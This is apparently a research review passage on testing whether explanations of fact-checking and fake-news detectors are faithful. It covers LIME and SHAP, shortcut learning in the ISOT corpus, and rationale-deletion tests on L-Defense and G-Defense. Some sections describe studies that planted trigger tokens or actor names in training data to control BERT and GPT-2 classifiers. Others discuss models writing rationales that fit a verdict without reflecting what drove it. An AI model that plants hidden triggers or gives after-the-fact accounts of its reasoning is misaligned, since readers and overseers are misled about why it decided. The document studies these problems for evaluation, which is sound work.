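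Two of the five verifiers, RoBERTa and GFCE, were fine-tuned for the task. GFCE is a version of DistilBERT that learns to predict the verdict and mark the useful evidence at the same time. The other three, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are language models from 2024 and 2025 that were prompted for a verdict and the evidence behind it. RoBERTa was the only verifier without its own explainer.

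The claims came from four datasets: FEVEROUS, which extends FEVER with evidence from tables; SciFact, which covers scientific claims; FM2, from a game in which players write claims that are hard to check; and AVeriTeC, which has real claims checked against the web. Bussotti and colleagues used FEVEROUS both with and without the label "not enough information", making five test sets. In each, they mixed evidence annotators had marked as relevant with irrelevant evidence, or *noise*.

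To explain a verdict, the program keeps the claim fixed, samples different subsets of the evidence and runs the verifier on each. LIME or SHAP then fits

prediction ≈ Σ φ(sᵢ) + φ₀,

where φ(sᵢ) is the contribution of evidence piece sᵢ and φ₀ is whatever the pieces don't account for. RoBERTa and GFCE received 500 perturbed inputs per explanation. Llama received only 100, because each run of such a large model is expensive, and Bussotti and colleagues treat its scores as a rough diagnosis. The shortage matters most for claims with many pieces. Seven pieces have 128 possible subsets, but twenty have more than a million. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received no LIME or SHAP scores at all, since each explanation would have taken hundreds of paid requests.

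The main test was whether an explanation could separate useful evidence from noise. For LIME and SHAP, a piece of evidence counted as useful if the absolute value of its contribution exceeded a threshold. The threshold was the one that best reproduced the annotators' marks on 100 training claims.

On GFCE, the post-hoc scores beat the built-in explainer in 13 of 15 comparisons (three measures on each of the five test sets). SHAP beat LIME in 62% of the comparisons on accuracy, 69% on finding useful evidence and 54% on finding noise. Llama's own selections were particularly good for finding useful evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, with the highest accuracy and the best detection of noise on four of the five test sets.

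### What the yardstick measures

All these results measure agreement with the evidence that people marked, so by themselves they show plausibility, not faithfulness. In several cases, one of the study's baselines had overall accuracy comparable to that of the more sophisticated methods without ever running the verifier, though it was much worse at finding useful evidence on four of the five test sets. This baseline, TF-IDF, scores each piece of evidence by the words it shares with the claim, giving rare words more weight, so its scores are the same for all five verifiers.

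The same reservation applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its high scores show that it can recognise relevant evidence when asked to list it. But it might have reached its verdict from memory, or from the wording of the claim, and then picked out the sentences that a careful fact-checker would cite. Bussotti and colleagues note that the scores "do not establish whether the selected evidence drove the model prediction". A first test would be to remove the evidence Claude selected and ask for the verdict again, which takes one more request per claim. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that has memorised the answer can repeat it without the evidence.

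Agreement with the annotators is slightly more informative when the scores come from LIME or SHAP, because those scores measure how the verifier's output changed when the evidence was changed. If the evidence the annotators marked had not affected GFCE's output, accurate scores for it would have been near zero and would have matched the annotations poorly. The 13 wins therefore suggest that the marked evidence does affect GFCE's verdicts, and that GFCE's built-in explainer misses some of this effect. Bussotti and colleagues draw a similar conclusion.

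They don't show that the response is large. The program chose a separate threshold for each verifier and dataset, so a piece could count as useful after moving the output only slightly, if the noise moved the output even less. For GFCE's verdicts of "supports" and "refutes", the average contribution of the highest-ranked piece never exceeded about 0.2 on any test set. An interface that highlighted that piece in bright green would point to the right sentence but exaggerate its part in the verdict.

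### The part that no evidence explains

The φ₀ term, which Bussotti and colleagues call the claim/baseline component, accounted for much of RoBERTa's and GFCE's verdicts. On AVeriTeC, it dominated both models' verdicts for all three labels. On the two-label version of FEVEROUS, RoBERTa's "refutes" verdicts drew mostly on useful evidence, but for "supports", the baseline was the only component whose median clearly differed from zero. RoBERTa may have defaulted to "supports" when it detected nothing against a claim. If so, highlighting a supporting sentence would misrepresent how the model reached that verdict, however well the sentence supported the claim.

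On AVeriTeC, a single piece of evidence often contributed heavily to a "not enough information" verdict in both fine-tuned models, which is odd because the label means that evidence is lacking. Bussotti and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few such claims for the models to learn the label. Llama seemed to spread its reliance over more pieces of evidence, but this is less certain because the number of perturbations was small.

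A large baseline does not prove that the verifier judged the claim by its wording. The claim stays the same in every perturbed input, so the baseline includes its influence, but it also includes the influence of everything else that stays the same, such as the verifier's general tendency to answer "refuted". Suppose that, without evidence, a verifier gives "refuted" an average probability of 0.60 over many unrelated claims, and 0.64 for the claim about Port Ellery's tap water. Then 0.60 of the 0.64 baseline comes from that general tendency, and only 0.04 is specific to this claim.

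The fitting method also affects the baseline, φ₀. In the two-cue example, the constant of the equally weighted linear fit was well above the detector's real output with neither cue, and redundant evidence can distort a verifier's baseline in the same way. The baseline can also miss some of the claim's influence. The claim's wording determines whether a test report counts for or against it, and this effect appears in the report's score. Bussotti and colleagues therefore warn against reading the baseline as a purely causal effect of the claim.

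### Judging a claim without its evidence

Independent evidence suggests that verifiers may use the claim's wording. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues found that models trained on FEVER could often predict the label from the claim alone. FEVER's claims were written by altering Wikipedia sentences. If the writers used "not" or "only" more often in false claims than in true ones, a model can learn to rely on those words and ignore the evidence.

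A direct test of this is to keep the claim and swap the evidence so that the correct label changes. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) ran this test on FEVER with GPT-2, an early language model, trained for the task on 50,000 examples. When the part of the model that predicts the label could use the claim, it was about 84% accurate but tended to keep its original answer after the swap. When it could use only the model's representation of the evidence, its accuracy fell to about 44%. In the swapped cases, this version predicted the label supported by the new evidence about 46% of the time and kept the old label about 23% of the time.

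The more accurate version was therefore less responsive to evidence, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it. A rationale extracted from such a verifier could match the annotators' sentence exactly and still have had little influence on the verdict. For the Port Ellery claim, a tester could replace the water authority's report with one that did find a link to memory loss. If the verifier still answers "refuted", the evidence it highlights didn't decide the verdict.

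## Tests on detectors that rely on known shortcuts

An explanation is easier to check when an experiment has already shown which cue a detector uses. For example, if adding a news agency's name changes a verdict from "fake" to "real", a faithful explanation of the "real" verdict should rank that name among the most important words. This check doesn't require human annotators or a test that deletes the words the explanation highlights.

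The tester first has to establish that the cue correlates with the label in the training data and that the detector responds to the cue. Counting words in the dataset can establish only the correlation, because a detector may not use a cue if other cues make it unnecessary.

### How the ISOT corpus gives away its labels

The ISOT corpus, on which Siwek and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, contains several shortcuts. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) measured them one at a time. The agency name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, usually in the opening dateline. Each article also has a subject field, which is always "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and one of six other values for fake ones. A classifier given only this field reached an F1 of 1.000.

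The two shares that F1 combines, of correct "fake" verdicts and of fake articles found, are called precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best of Verma's four simple text classifiers found 3,536 fake articles, missed 44 and wrongly called 24 real articles fake. Its precision was 0.9933, its recall 0.9877 and its F1 0.9905.

Duplicate articles are the third source of leakage. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set, so a classifier can label them from memory.

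Verma measured the effect of these flaws using a logistic regression on single words and two-word phrases. All rows below exclude the subject field.

| Text given to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Title and body, unaltered | 0.9935 |
| Agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Agency name and duplicates removed | 0.9814 |
| The same, without the 100 highest-weight words | 0.9600 |
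| The same, without the 1,000 highest-weight words | 0.9263 |

Removing all three sources of leakage still leaves an F1 of 0.9814. Reuters reports differ from the articles on the unreliable websites in many other ways, and Verma describes the shortcut as a register rather than a token. The words with the largest weights include "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from the picture credits and embedded media of web pages. None of these words bears on whether a story is true. A classifier trained on only 543 articles reached 0.933.

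These figures show how well a classifier can do on this corpus, and a particular detector may behave differently. The classifier in the second row was trained without the name, so, as with retraining after removal, the small drop in performance doesn't show that a detector trained on unaltered articles ignores "Reuters". Such a detector may depend heavily on the name. Siwek and colleagues don't mention removing it, and "reuters" still appears in an article they use to illustrate Integrated Gradients. Only adding the name to their networks' inputs and removing it would show whether those networks used it.

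### What a short list of words can show

Most interfaces display only the highest-scoring words. Whether this is enough depends on how the detector spreads its reliance across the text. An average ISOT article contains about 190 of the words and phrases in Verma's vocabulary. Suppose two detectors each add up 190 contributions for the same article, get a total of 3.8, and convert it to a 0.978 probability of "real".

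| | One strong cue | Spread-out style |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 3.6 from the agency name, 0.2 from everything else | 0.02 from each of 190 features |
| Share of the total in the top ten | About 95% | 5% |
| Probability without the agency name (left) or the top ten (right) | 0.55 | 0.973 |

A list of ten words explains nearly all of the verdict from the detector with one strong cue. For the other detector, the list misleads even when all ten scores are exactly right, because it leads readers to think that those words decided the verdict. It would be more useful to tell readers that the article reads like an agency report, but no single word shows this. Showing all 190 scores would be more complete, but readers would have to recognise the style in a page of faint shading. A developer could at least state what share of the total the displayed words account for.

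The argument is an inference from the audit, since Verma did not test LIME or SHAP, but some published LIME output on the same corpus is consistent with it. In *New explainability method for BERT-based model in fake news detection*, Szczepański, Pawlicki and colleagues (2021) trained a DistilBERT-based detector on ISOT titles and showed the five words that LIME scored highest. The detector rated "Turkey-backed rebels in Syria put IS jihadists through rehab" as real with a probability that rounded to 1.00, yet the largest LIME weight was 0.02 and the five weights totalled 0.07. A style that extends over the whole title would produce such small weights, but so would interchangeable cues or a tendency to call any title real unless it has sensational wording. In a fake title about the FBI, LIME gave "Just", "Gave", "A", "Hillary" and "Clinton" weights between 0.17 and 0.28.

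Szczepański and colleagues also tried *Anchors*, a method that looks for a set of words that is enough to determine the verdict. In their version, the program hides other words at random and accepts a set if the verdict stays the same at least 95% of the time. For the title about Syria, it found "rehab", "Turkey" and "through". For titles that the detector called fake, it commonly found no such set, whereas LIME always returns its top five words. The search may have missed one, but an empty result may also mean that a few words are not enough to determine the verdict.

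### When the topic changes

A more powerful model doesn't necessarily rely less on shortcuts. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT on the cleaned ISOT articles and compared it with the best simple classifier. In one experiment, both models trained on articles from some subject categories and then classified articles from others. The real articles were about politics in the training data and world news in the test data.

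| Test | Simple classifier, F1 | DistilBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| New subjects | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| New subjects, with the random split's share of fakes | 0.943 | 0.689 |

Part of the fall comes from the test set, where only 11.9% of the articles were fake, compared with 46.1% in the random split. The last row corrects for this, and DistilBERT still does much worse. It found 99.9% of the fake articles, but only because it labeled most articles fake, including about 77% of the real ones.

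The real test articles also came from Reuters, so a detector that had learned only the agency's house style should have labelled them real. DistilBERT had probably also learned to associate "real" with particular subjects. Verma can't fully separate the two causes, because the subject categories may differ in where and when their articles were collected.

Over five training runs, DistilBERT's average F1 was 0.9999 on held-out articles from the familiar subjects and 0.26 on articles from the new ones, so ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. A developer could easily miss it even with faithful word highlights, because political terms look like a reasonable basis for a verdict on a political article. The developer would have to compare explanations across subjects, or simply test the detector on another subject.

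Verma then trained the models on the whole cleaned corpus and tested them on 1,267 short political statements from LIAR. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake item gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The logistic regression scored 0.54, the best simple classifier 0.56 and DistilBERT 0.57. None was as accurate as calling every statement real. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles 415, so some of the failure may be due to length and format. Even so, an explanation in which an ISOT-trained detector weighs a story's facts needs strong evidence.

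### Cues that SHAP found in tweets

Highlights can lead developers to shortcuts they hadn't suspected. In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to a RoBERTa detector for tweets about COVID-19. Standard preprocessing had replaced every web address with the same placeholder, and SHAP gave high scores to pieces of it. After the researchers removed web addresses, hashtags, emoticons and user names and retrained the detector, SHAP still gave large scores to names such as "Rwanda", "Tanzania" and "Netflix". They then replaced each name with its category, such as "person" or "location", and retrained again.

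They repeated the full procedure with three collections of tweets, training on one and testing on all three. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for fake and real items, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Constraint | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| Constraint | CTF | 31.5 | 54.0 |
| Constraint | COVID-19 Fake News | 55.0 | 59.0 |
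| CTF | CTF | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| CTF | Constraint | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| CTF | COVID-19 Fake News | 31.0 | 41.9 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | COVID-19 Fake News | 99.1 | 90.3 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | Constraint | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | CTF | 54.2 | 52.9 |

Detectors transferred better to another collection in five of six cases. The original scores on Constraint were 26.1 and 25.4, below the score of about 33 from calling every tweet fake, which suggests that some cues led to the wrong label there.

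This is good evidence that the detectors relied on features peculiar to their training data, but weaker evidence that SHAP ranked those features correctly. González Silot and colleagues removed whole categories of text, including many items that SHAP may have scored low, and did not compare this with removing only low-scoring items. Their results support using SHAP to find candidate features to test. The web-address placeholder was also an easy case, since a single token stood for every address and could appear directly in a list of words. A rarer cue can drop out of a list averaged over the dataset, as outlet names did in Bašić and colleagues' study.

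### Sentiment, style, topic and perplexity

Some shortcuts don't correspond to particular words. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 16 datasets with shortcuts of this kind. Fourteen were existing collections of misinformation, and the researchers made the other two by turning question-and-answer pairs into true and false statements.

They began with four properties that already varied in the datasets: sentiment, style, topic and *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text's words. Separate classifiers labelled each item by property, for example as positive or negative in sentiment. The researchers then chose training items so that the property correlated with whether an item was real or fake, and test items with the opposite correlation. If most fake items in the training set were negative and most real ones positive, the test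 set would have the reverse. A detector that had learned to call negative stories fake would get most of the test items wrong.

The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa, an encoder related to BERT, on two familiar datasets. In the control condition, the researchers chose the same number of training items at random.

| Property | PolitiFact, control | PolitiFact, reversed | GossipCop, control | GossipCop, reversed |
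|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.0% | 85.0% | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| Style | 92.9% | 85.7% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| Topic | 100.0% | 94.3% | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| Perplexity | 97.1% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 25.6% |

Most of these changes are modest, and one is in the opposite direction. The percentages appear to come from test sets of only 14 to 43 items, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The fall from 79.1% to 25.6% is too large to be explained by chance. On one of the new datasets, reversing the style lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 14.1%.

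Wan and colleagues then created stronger shortcuts by having Llama 3 rewrite the items. The prompts asked for a positive or negative sentiment, a formal or informal tone, simple or complex words, or text that seemed to come from a young, old, male or female author. The researchers again reversed the relation between property and label for the test. Human reviewers judged whether the rewritten items were true or false with 91.2% accuracy, which suggests that the rewriting mostly left their truth or falsity unchanged.

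| Shortcut | BERT | DeBERTa | Mistral, prompted | Llama 3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 80.2% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 11.2% | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Word choice | 7.0% | 6.4% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 53.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 53.6% |

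An accuracy of 7% on a choice between two labels is far worse than guessing. BERT and DeBERTa followed the cue so closely that reversing it reversed most of their verdicts. Three other trained detectors, all designed to resist such biases, also fell to between 6.8% and 22.9% accuracy when the researchers used general rewriting or changed sentiment, tone or word choice. Changing the author's apparent age or gender had little effect, probably because the rewriting failed. Human experts could hardly tell which kind of author Llama 3 had tried to imitate, though their judgments of sentiment, tone and word choice closely matched what was intended.

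Two further experiments support this reading. After training on the sentiment shortcut, DeBERTa's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of unrelated texts rose by up to 26.7%. When a language model paraphrased the items before both training and testing, BERT's accuracy under the word-choice shortcut rose from 7.0% to 63.4%.

The experiment cannot show that the two prompted models respond to deeper meaning, although Wan and colleagues describe the models as robust and take this as a sign that they do. Wan and colleagues prompted the models without training them on the altered items, so the models had no opportunity to learn the planted relation. Their accuracy was also close to guessing from the start. A fair comparison would fine-tune these models on the same items as BERT. Prompted models can still have biases of their own, such as the suspicion of entertainment news that Lai investigated.

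These experiments did not test explanation methods, but the altered detectors would make good test cases for them. A faithful highlight should mark emotional words if the detector relies on sentiment, and many ordinary words, each slightly, if it relies on word choice. Reliance on perplexity is even harder to show with highlights, because perplexity depends on how words follow one another. Even if a word's score correctly reflects its effect on the output, the reader may not learn that the detector was responding to how predictable the text was.

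### Planted tokens

Researchers have more control when they create the shortcut themselves. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted meaningless tokens in film reviews and in comments labelled for toxicity, then scored attribution methods on how well they found these tokens. Three kinds of rule linked the tokens to the labels. In the simplest, one token means label 0 and another means label 1. In another, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the last, both tokens are present and their order determines the label.

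To make an example, the program takes a real text, inserts the tokens at random positions and sets the label by the rule, whatever the text says. These examples make the training set 20% larger. A model trained on the mixture must pass two checks before anyone examines its explanations:

- It must label new texts containing the tokens almost perfectly. The BERT and LSTM models in the study got at least 99.7% of them right.
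- A model trained only on the original texts must do no better than guessing on the same test. These models scored 50%.

Together the checks show that the trained model uses the planted tokens and that the rest of the text doesn't predict the label. The researchers can then calculate *precision*, here the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that were planted. If the rule involves two tokens and a method ranks only one of them in its top two, its precision for that text is 0.5.

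These are the results for BERT on the longer film reviews, which average roughly 200 tokens:

| Attribution method | One token | Token with a companion | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 100 altered texts | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
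| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The settings matter as much as the choice of method. On the same model and texts, Integrated Gradients found the single token nearly every time with one baseline and about a quarter of the time with another. The zero baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, was a poor choice here. LIME needed many altered texts to find two-token rules.

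The plain gradient did best on BERT, even though it can be close to zero when a model is certain. It can still identify a planted token if that token's gradient is larger than those of the other tokens, even when all the gradients are small. But this version measures only the size of a token's influence, not which label the token favours. It also did much worse on the LSTM, with a precision of about 0.5 for both two-token rules. Bastings and colleagues, who did not test SHAP, conclude that a method's success with one model or one kind of shortcut doesn't guarantee success with another.

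High precision is also weak evidence that a method would work on a detector that relies on style, because the planted cue is as concentrated as possible and the rule has no exceptions. A perfect score on the ordered pair shows only that the method found the two tokens, and a user would still have to work out that their order mattered.

No published study appears to have tested whether explanations of a fake-news detector reveal a shortcut it is known to use. Wan and colleagues planted shortcuts in news items but didn't score explanations, and Bastings and colleagues scored explanations only on other kinds of text. The ISOT corpus would be convenient for combining the two approaches. A researcher could train a detector on the unaltered articles, confirm that inserting or deleting "Reuters" changes its verdicts, and measure how often LIME and SHAP rank "Reuters" as the most important word.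 The test would work only for articles that contain the name, since these methods can't highlight a missing word.

### Looking inside the network

The experiments on news detectors described so far are behavioural, meaning that researchers changed the text or the training data and observed the verdicts. Researchers can also change a network's *activations*, the numbers its components compute while processing a text, which can show which parts of the network carry a cue to the output.

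In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut in the film reviews they used to train a GPT-2 classifier. They made one actor's name appear only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although reviews with planted names made up just 0.3% of the training set, the model's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original names to 54.3% when the researchers inserted the name associated with negative reviews.

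To find where this happened, they ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name. They then reran the version with the planted name, replacing one component's output with its output from the neutral run. If this changed the model's preference between the labels, the component carried some of the name's influence. A few attention heads in the last layers contributed most, reading information that earlier layers had attached to the name. The name alone could cause these heads to push the model towards a label.

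The researchers then tested whether they had found enough of the mechanism to reproduce the planted name's effect. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with a neutral name and 63.5% with the planted name. When they kept the neutral name but copied in the identified activations from the planted-name run, accuracy fell to 72.1%. The identified parts therefore accounted for a little over half of the effect. Switching off the heads reduced the average accuracy loss from misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6 and hardly changed accuracy on reviews with their original names.

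Eshuijs and colleagues also compared attribution methods by how well their scores separated a planted name from a random one. LIME did better than Integrated Gradients. A new method, which traces the output of the influential heads back to individual tokens, separated the names most clearly and needed one run of the model instead of LIME's 3,000. However, a model may gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop, and the method would then highlight the full stop.

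There appears to be no comparable study of a fake-news detector. The closest is *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), which is about distinguishing machine-written from human-written text. It trains simple classifiers on the activations of 9,216 neurons in BERT, then copies activations between the two kinds of text. The signal is "easy to inject, hard to erase" because many neurons carry it redundantly. A fake-news detector that relies on a publisher's style might behave similarly, but the two tasks differ enough that this would need testing.

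Interventions inside a network can mislead too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes an edit that changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using before. According to the survey, redundancy also complicates these tests, as it does deletion tests. If a researcher switched off the attention head that responds to "Reuters" in an ISOT-trained detector and the verdict stayed at "real", the word "said" and the weekday names might have been enough to keep it there.

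## Tests that remove steps from a model's written reasons

Language models can easily explain a verdict in sentences, and many recent detectors display these rationales beside the verdict. A written rationale can express reasons that highlighted words can't, such as an article's resemblance to an agency report. It may contain hardly any of the article's own words, so deleting words from the article is an awkward way to test it. If the model wrote the rationale before the verdict, a tester can delete parts of the rationale and see whether the verdict changes.

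### Reasons before and after the verdict

A prompted detector that writes its reasons before its verdict produces what Sun calls *chain-of-thought reasoning*, a series of steps leading to the verdict. Each step may or may not affect that verdict.

When the label comes first, the rationale can't have affected it, but it may still describe the cause correctly. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, describe two ways this could happen. The same weights produce the label and the explanation, so the model might be able to simulate its own classification while explaining it. Or it might imitate people so well in both classifying and explaining that the two match. On the first possibility, they cite Kadavath et al. (2022), who found that language models were poor at modelling themselves.

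If a model gives its label before its rationale, deleting sentences from the rationale can't show how the model chose that label. A tester could put the rationale before the label and run the model again, but that would test how the model labels a different input.

### L-Defense

Some detectors use several models in sequence, and the text that readers see may come from any stage. In L-Defense, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) present in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, a language model argues both sides of a claim before another model decides. They assume that the side closer to the truth usually has more informative and better-reasoned evidence, so the language model will write a stronger case for it.

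L-Defense works in four steps:

1. An extractor based on RoBERTa reads web reports about the claim and gives every sentence two scores, one for how well it supports the claim being true and one for false. It keeps the ten best sentences for each side.
2. A language model receives the claim, one of the two labels and that side's ten sentences, with a warning that they are mixed with noise. It writes a short rationale for the label it was given. It then does the same for the other label.
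3. A second RoBERTa model reads the claim and both rationales and predicts the verdict.
4. The program displays the rationale that matches the verdict, or both if the verdict is "half true".

For the Port Ellery story, one rationale might cite the water authority's tests, and the other might cite the insiders' statements. If the classifier's verdict is "false", the reader sees only the rationale that cites the tests.

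Wang and colleagues tested L-Defense on RAWFC, a collection of claims from the fact-checking site Snopes labelled false, half true or true. With ChatGPT writing the rationales, L-Defense had a macro-F1 of 61.2, compared with 44.4 for ChatGPT prompted with the claim alone. On LIAR-RAW, which has six labels, L-Defense scored 30.5 and ChatGPT 25.1.

They then changed one part of the system at a time, using the version in which Llama 2 wrote the rationales:

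| Change to L-Defense | Macro-F1 on RAWFC |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1 |
| Classifier reads the extracted sentences instead of the rationales | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 writes the rationales without any evidence | 52.5 |
| Llama 2 writes them from randomly chosen sentences | 56.4 |
| Llama 2 writes them without an assigned label | 56.0 |
| ChatGPT gives the verdict instead of the trained classifier | 29.7 |

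Giving the classifier only the extracted sentences lowered its score by about eight points, so the written rationales clearly help. But rationales based on random sentences did nearly as well as those based on the selected ones, and with only 200 test claims, the four-point gap could partly be chance. This result also suggests that much of the benefit comes from something other than the selected evidence, perhaps Llama 2's own knowledge or how convincingly it can argue each side.

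### Which rationale moved the verdict

L-Defense generates both rationales before the verdict and feeds them directly into the classifier, so either could have influenced the verdict. This is a better starting point for a faithful explanation than a rationale written afterwards. However, the system is designed to compare the two rationales, and the reader sees only one of them when the verdict is "true" or "false".

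Suppose the classifier gives the Port Ellery claim these probabilities of being false:

| What the classifier reads | Probability of "false" |
|---|---|
| The claim and both rationales | 0.90 |
| The claim and the hidden case for "true" | 0.84 |
| The claim and the displayed case for "false" | 0.50 |

Removing the displayed rationale barely affects the verdict, but removing the hidden one leaves the classifier undecided. The classifier reached its verdict mainly because the case for "true" was weak. The displayed text about water tests may be accurate and relevant, but it didn't decide the verdict. The ablations can't show this because they compare average scores for whole systems instead of testing what drove individual verdicts.

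The classifier may also respond to how a rationale is written. One claim in RAWFC blamed the Obama administration for the shortage of N95 masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. L-Defense correctly classified it as half true and displayed both rationales. The rationale for "false" included a remark that the sentences given to the LLM criticised President Trump but provided no "concrete evidence" about what the Obama administration had done. If Llama 2 or ChatGPT tends to write such remarks when arguing for the wrong side, the classifier can learn to treat them as a sign of the losing case. Its verdict would then depend on the remark, while a reader would assume it depended on the facts about masks. A tester could check by deleting only that remark and running the classifier again.

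Deleting an entire rationale makes the input unusual, because the classifier always received two rationales in training. A less disruptive test would be to have the language model write a new rationale for the same side, with one fact left out.

### A summary written to fit the verdict

*A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (April 2026) presents G-Defense, the successor to L-Defense. GPT-3.5 first splits the claim into smaller claims and draws arrows between those that depend on one another. The Port Ellery claim might become "the tap water contains a contaminant" and "the contaminant causes memory loss", with an arrow from each to the full claim. For each smaller claim, the program retrieves the five most similar sentences from web reports, and GPT-3.5 writes one rationale for "true" and one for "false". A fine-tuned Flan-T5 model reads all of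 this as text and predicts the verdict.

G-Defense reached an average macro-F1 of 64.3 on RAWFC over three runs, about three points above L-Defense. In the ablation tests, the full system scored 65.7. It scored 56.1 without the smaller claims, and 55.9 with one rationale per smaller claim instead of two competing ones.

The explanation comes afterwards. GPT-3.5 receives the graph, the rationales and the predicted label y*, and produces

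(G*, T) = LLM(graph, rationales, y*),

where G* is the graph that readers see and T is a written summary. To make G*, GPT-3.5 decides whether each smaller claim is true in the light of the overall verdict, and the program removes the rationales that disagree with these decisions.

The verdict is an input to this step, so neither the summary nor the labels on the smaller claims can have contributed to it. Yet the graph shows two false claims with arrows leading to a false conclusion, as if the detector had judged the smaller claims and then combined them. The paper states that the graph "explicitly visualizes the reasoning process". But if Flan-T5 had wrongly predicted "true", GPT-3.5's prompt for judging the smaller claims would have included that label.

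A tester could measure how much the summary depends on the label by giving GPT-3.5 the same graph with the opposite label. If GPT-3.5 writes an equally confident summary for either label, the summary offers little information about why Flan-T5 chose the one it did. The test takes one extra request per claim.

The arrows came before the verdict, so they could have affected it, though the effect seems small. Removing them lowered the score on RAWFC from 65.7 to 63.4. The full system's scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs, so a 2.3-point difference on 200 claims is weak evidence of an effect. On the larger LIAR-RAW test set, the score fell from 32.1 to 30.6.

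### Ratings that need no detector

Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate explanations from 1 to 5 on the four properties used in the G-Defense evaluation described earlier. *Informativeness* is whether the text adds background or context, *soundness* is whether it seems valid and logical, and *readability* is whether it is grammatical and easy to follow. *Misleadingness* is how much the text conflicts with the claim's true label, so a lower score is better.

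One of the comparisons shows why these ratings can't measure faithfulness. For the "oracle" explanations, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the claim and its correct label and asked it to explain why the label was right. No detector had reached a verdict, so there was no decision for the text to be faithful to. These were the average ratings on RAWFC:

| Source of the explanation | Misleadingness | Informativeness | Soundness | Readability |
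|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.52 | 4.46 | 4.73 | 4.72 |
| L-Defense with ChatGPT | 1.91 | 4.17 | 4.41 | 4.49 |
| ChatGPT, given only the claim | 1.97 | 4.00 | 4.44 | 4.68 |
| CofCED | 2.74 | 2.89 | 1.93 | 2.46 |

The oracle did best on all four properties. CofCED, the detector with two selectors in sequence, did worst, mainly because it displays separate sentences from news reports, and these don't fit together as a paragraph. The sentences come from the material the detector processed, but the ratings don't take this into account.

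An explanation can get a worse misleadingness score for being faithful. If a detector calls a true agency report fake because the agency's name is missing, an accurate account of that error supports the wrong label and would probably be rated misleading, while an invented argument for the right label would score better. Human raters don't solve the problem. Ten volunteers rated explanations for 30 of the claims and also gave the oracle the best scores for misleadingness, soundness and readability.

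### Deleting one step at a time

A deletion test, unlike a rating, requires a model to reach a verdict again. Let x be the news item, y the verdict and E the rationale, divided into steps. The contribution of step eᵢ is

Δᵢ = log p(y | x, E) − log p(y | x, E without eᵢ).

The tester gives the model the news item and the full rationale, records the probability of the verdict, and repeats this with one step removed. The step's contribution is the log probability of the verdict with the full rationale minus the log probability without that step, so a positive contribution means the step made the verdict more likely. This is comprehensiveness with log probabilities, applied to sentences of the rationale instead of words of the article.

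Suppose a model writes four steps about the Port Ellery headline and then gives "fake" a probability of 0.90:

| Step deleted | Probability of "fake" without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "The only sources are unnamed insiders." | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| "The story cites no medical study." | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "Contaminated water has harmed people in other towns." | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| "The story is therefore probably fake." | 0.60 | 0.41 |

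The last step has by far the largest contribution, but it only states the verdict, without giving a reason, and the model can then repeat it. Testers who leave such sentences in will find that almost any rationale has a strong effect, so it makes sense to remove them before measuring anything else.

The third step has a negative contribution because it counts against the verdict. It can still be useful and faithful. The model may have taken it into account but given the other steps more weight, and a rationale that omitted it would be less complete. If developers use these scores to choose rationales for training a new detector, discarding every rationale with negative steps would teach the detector to mention only what supports its verdict.

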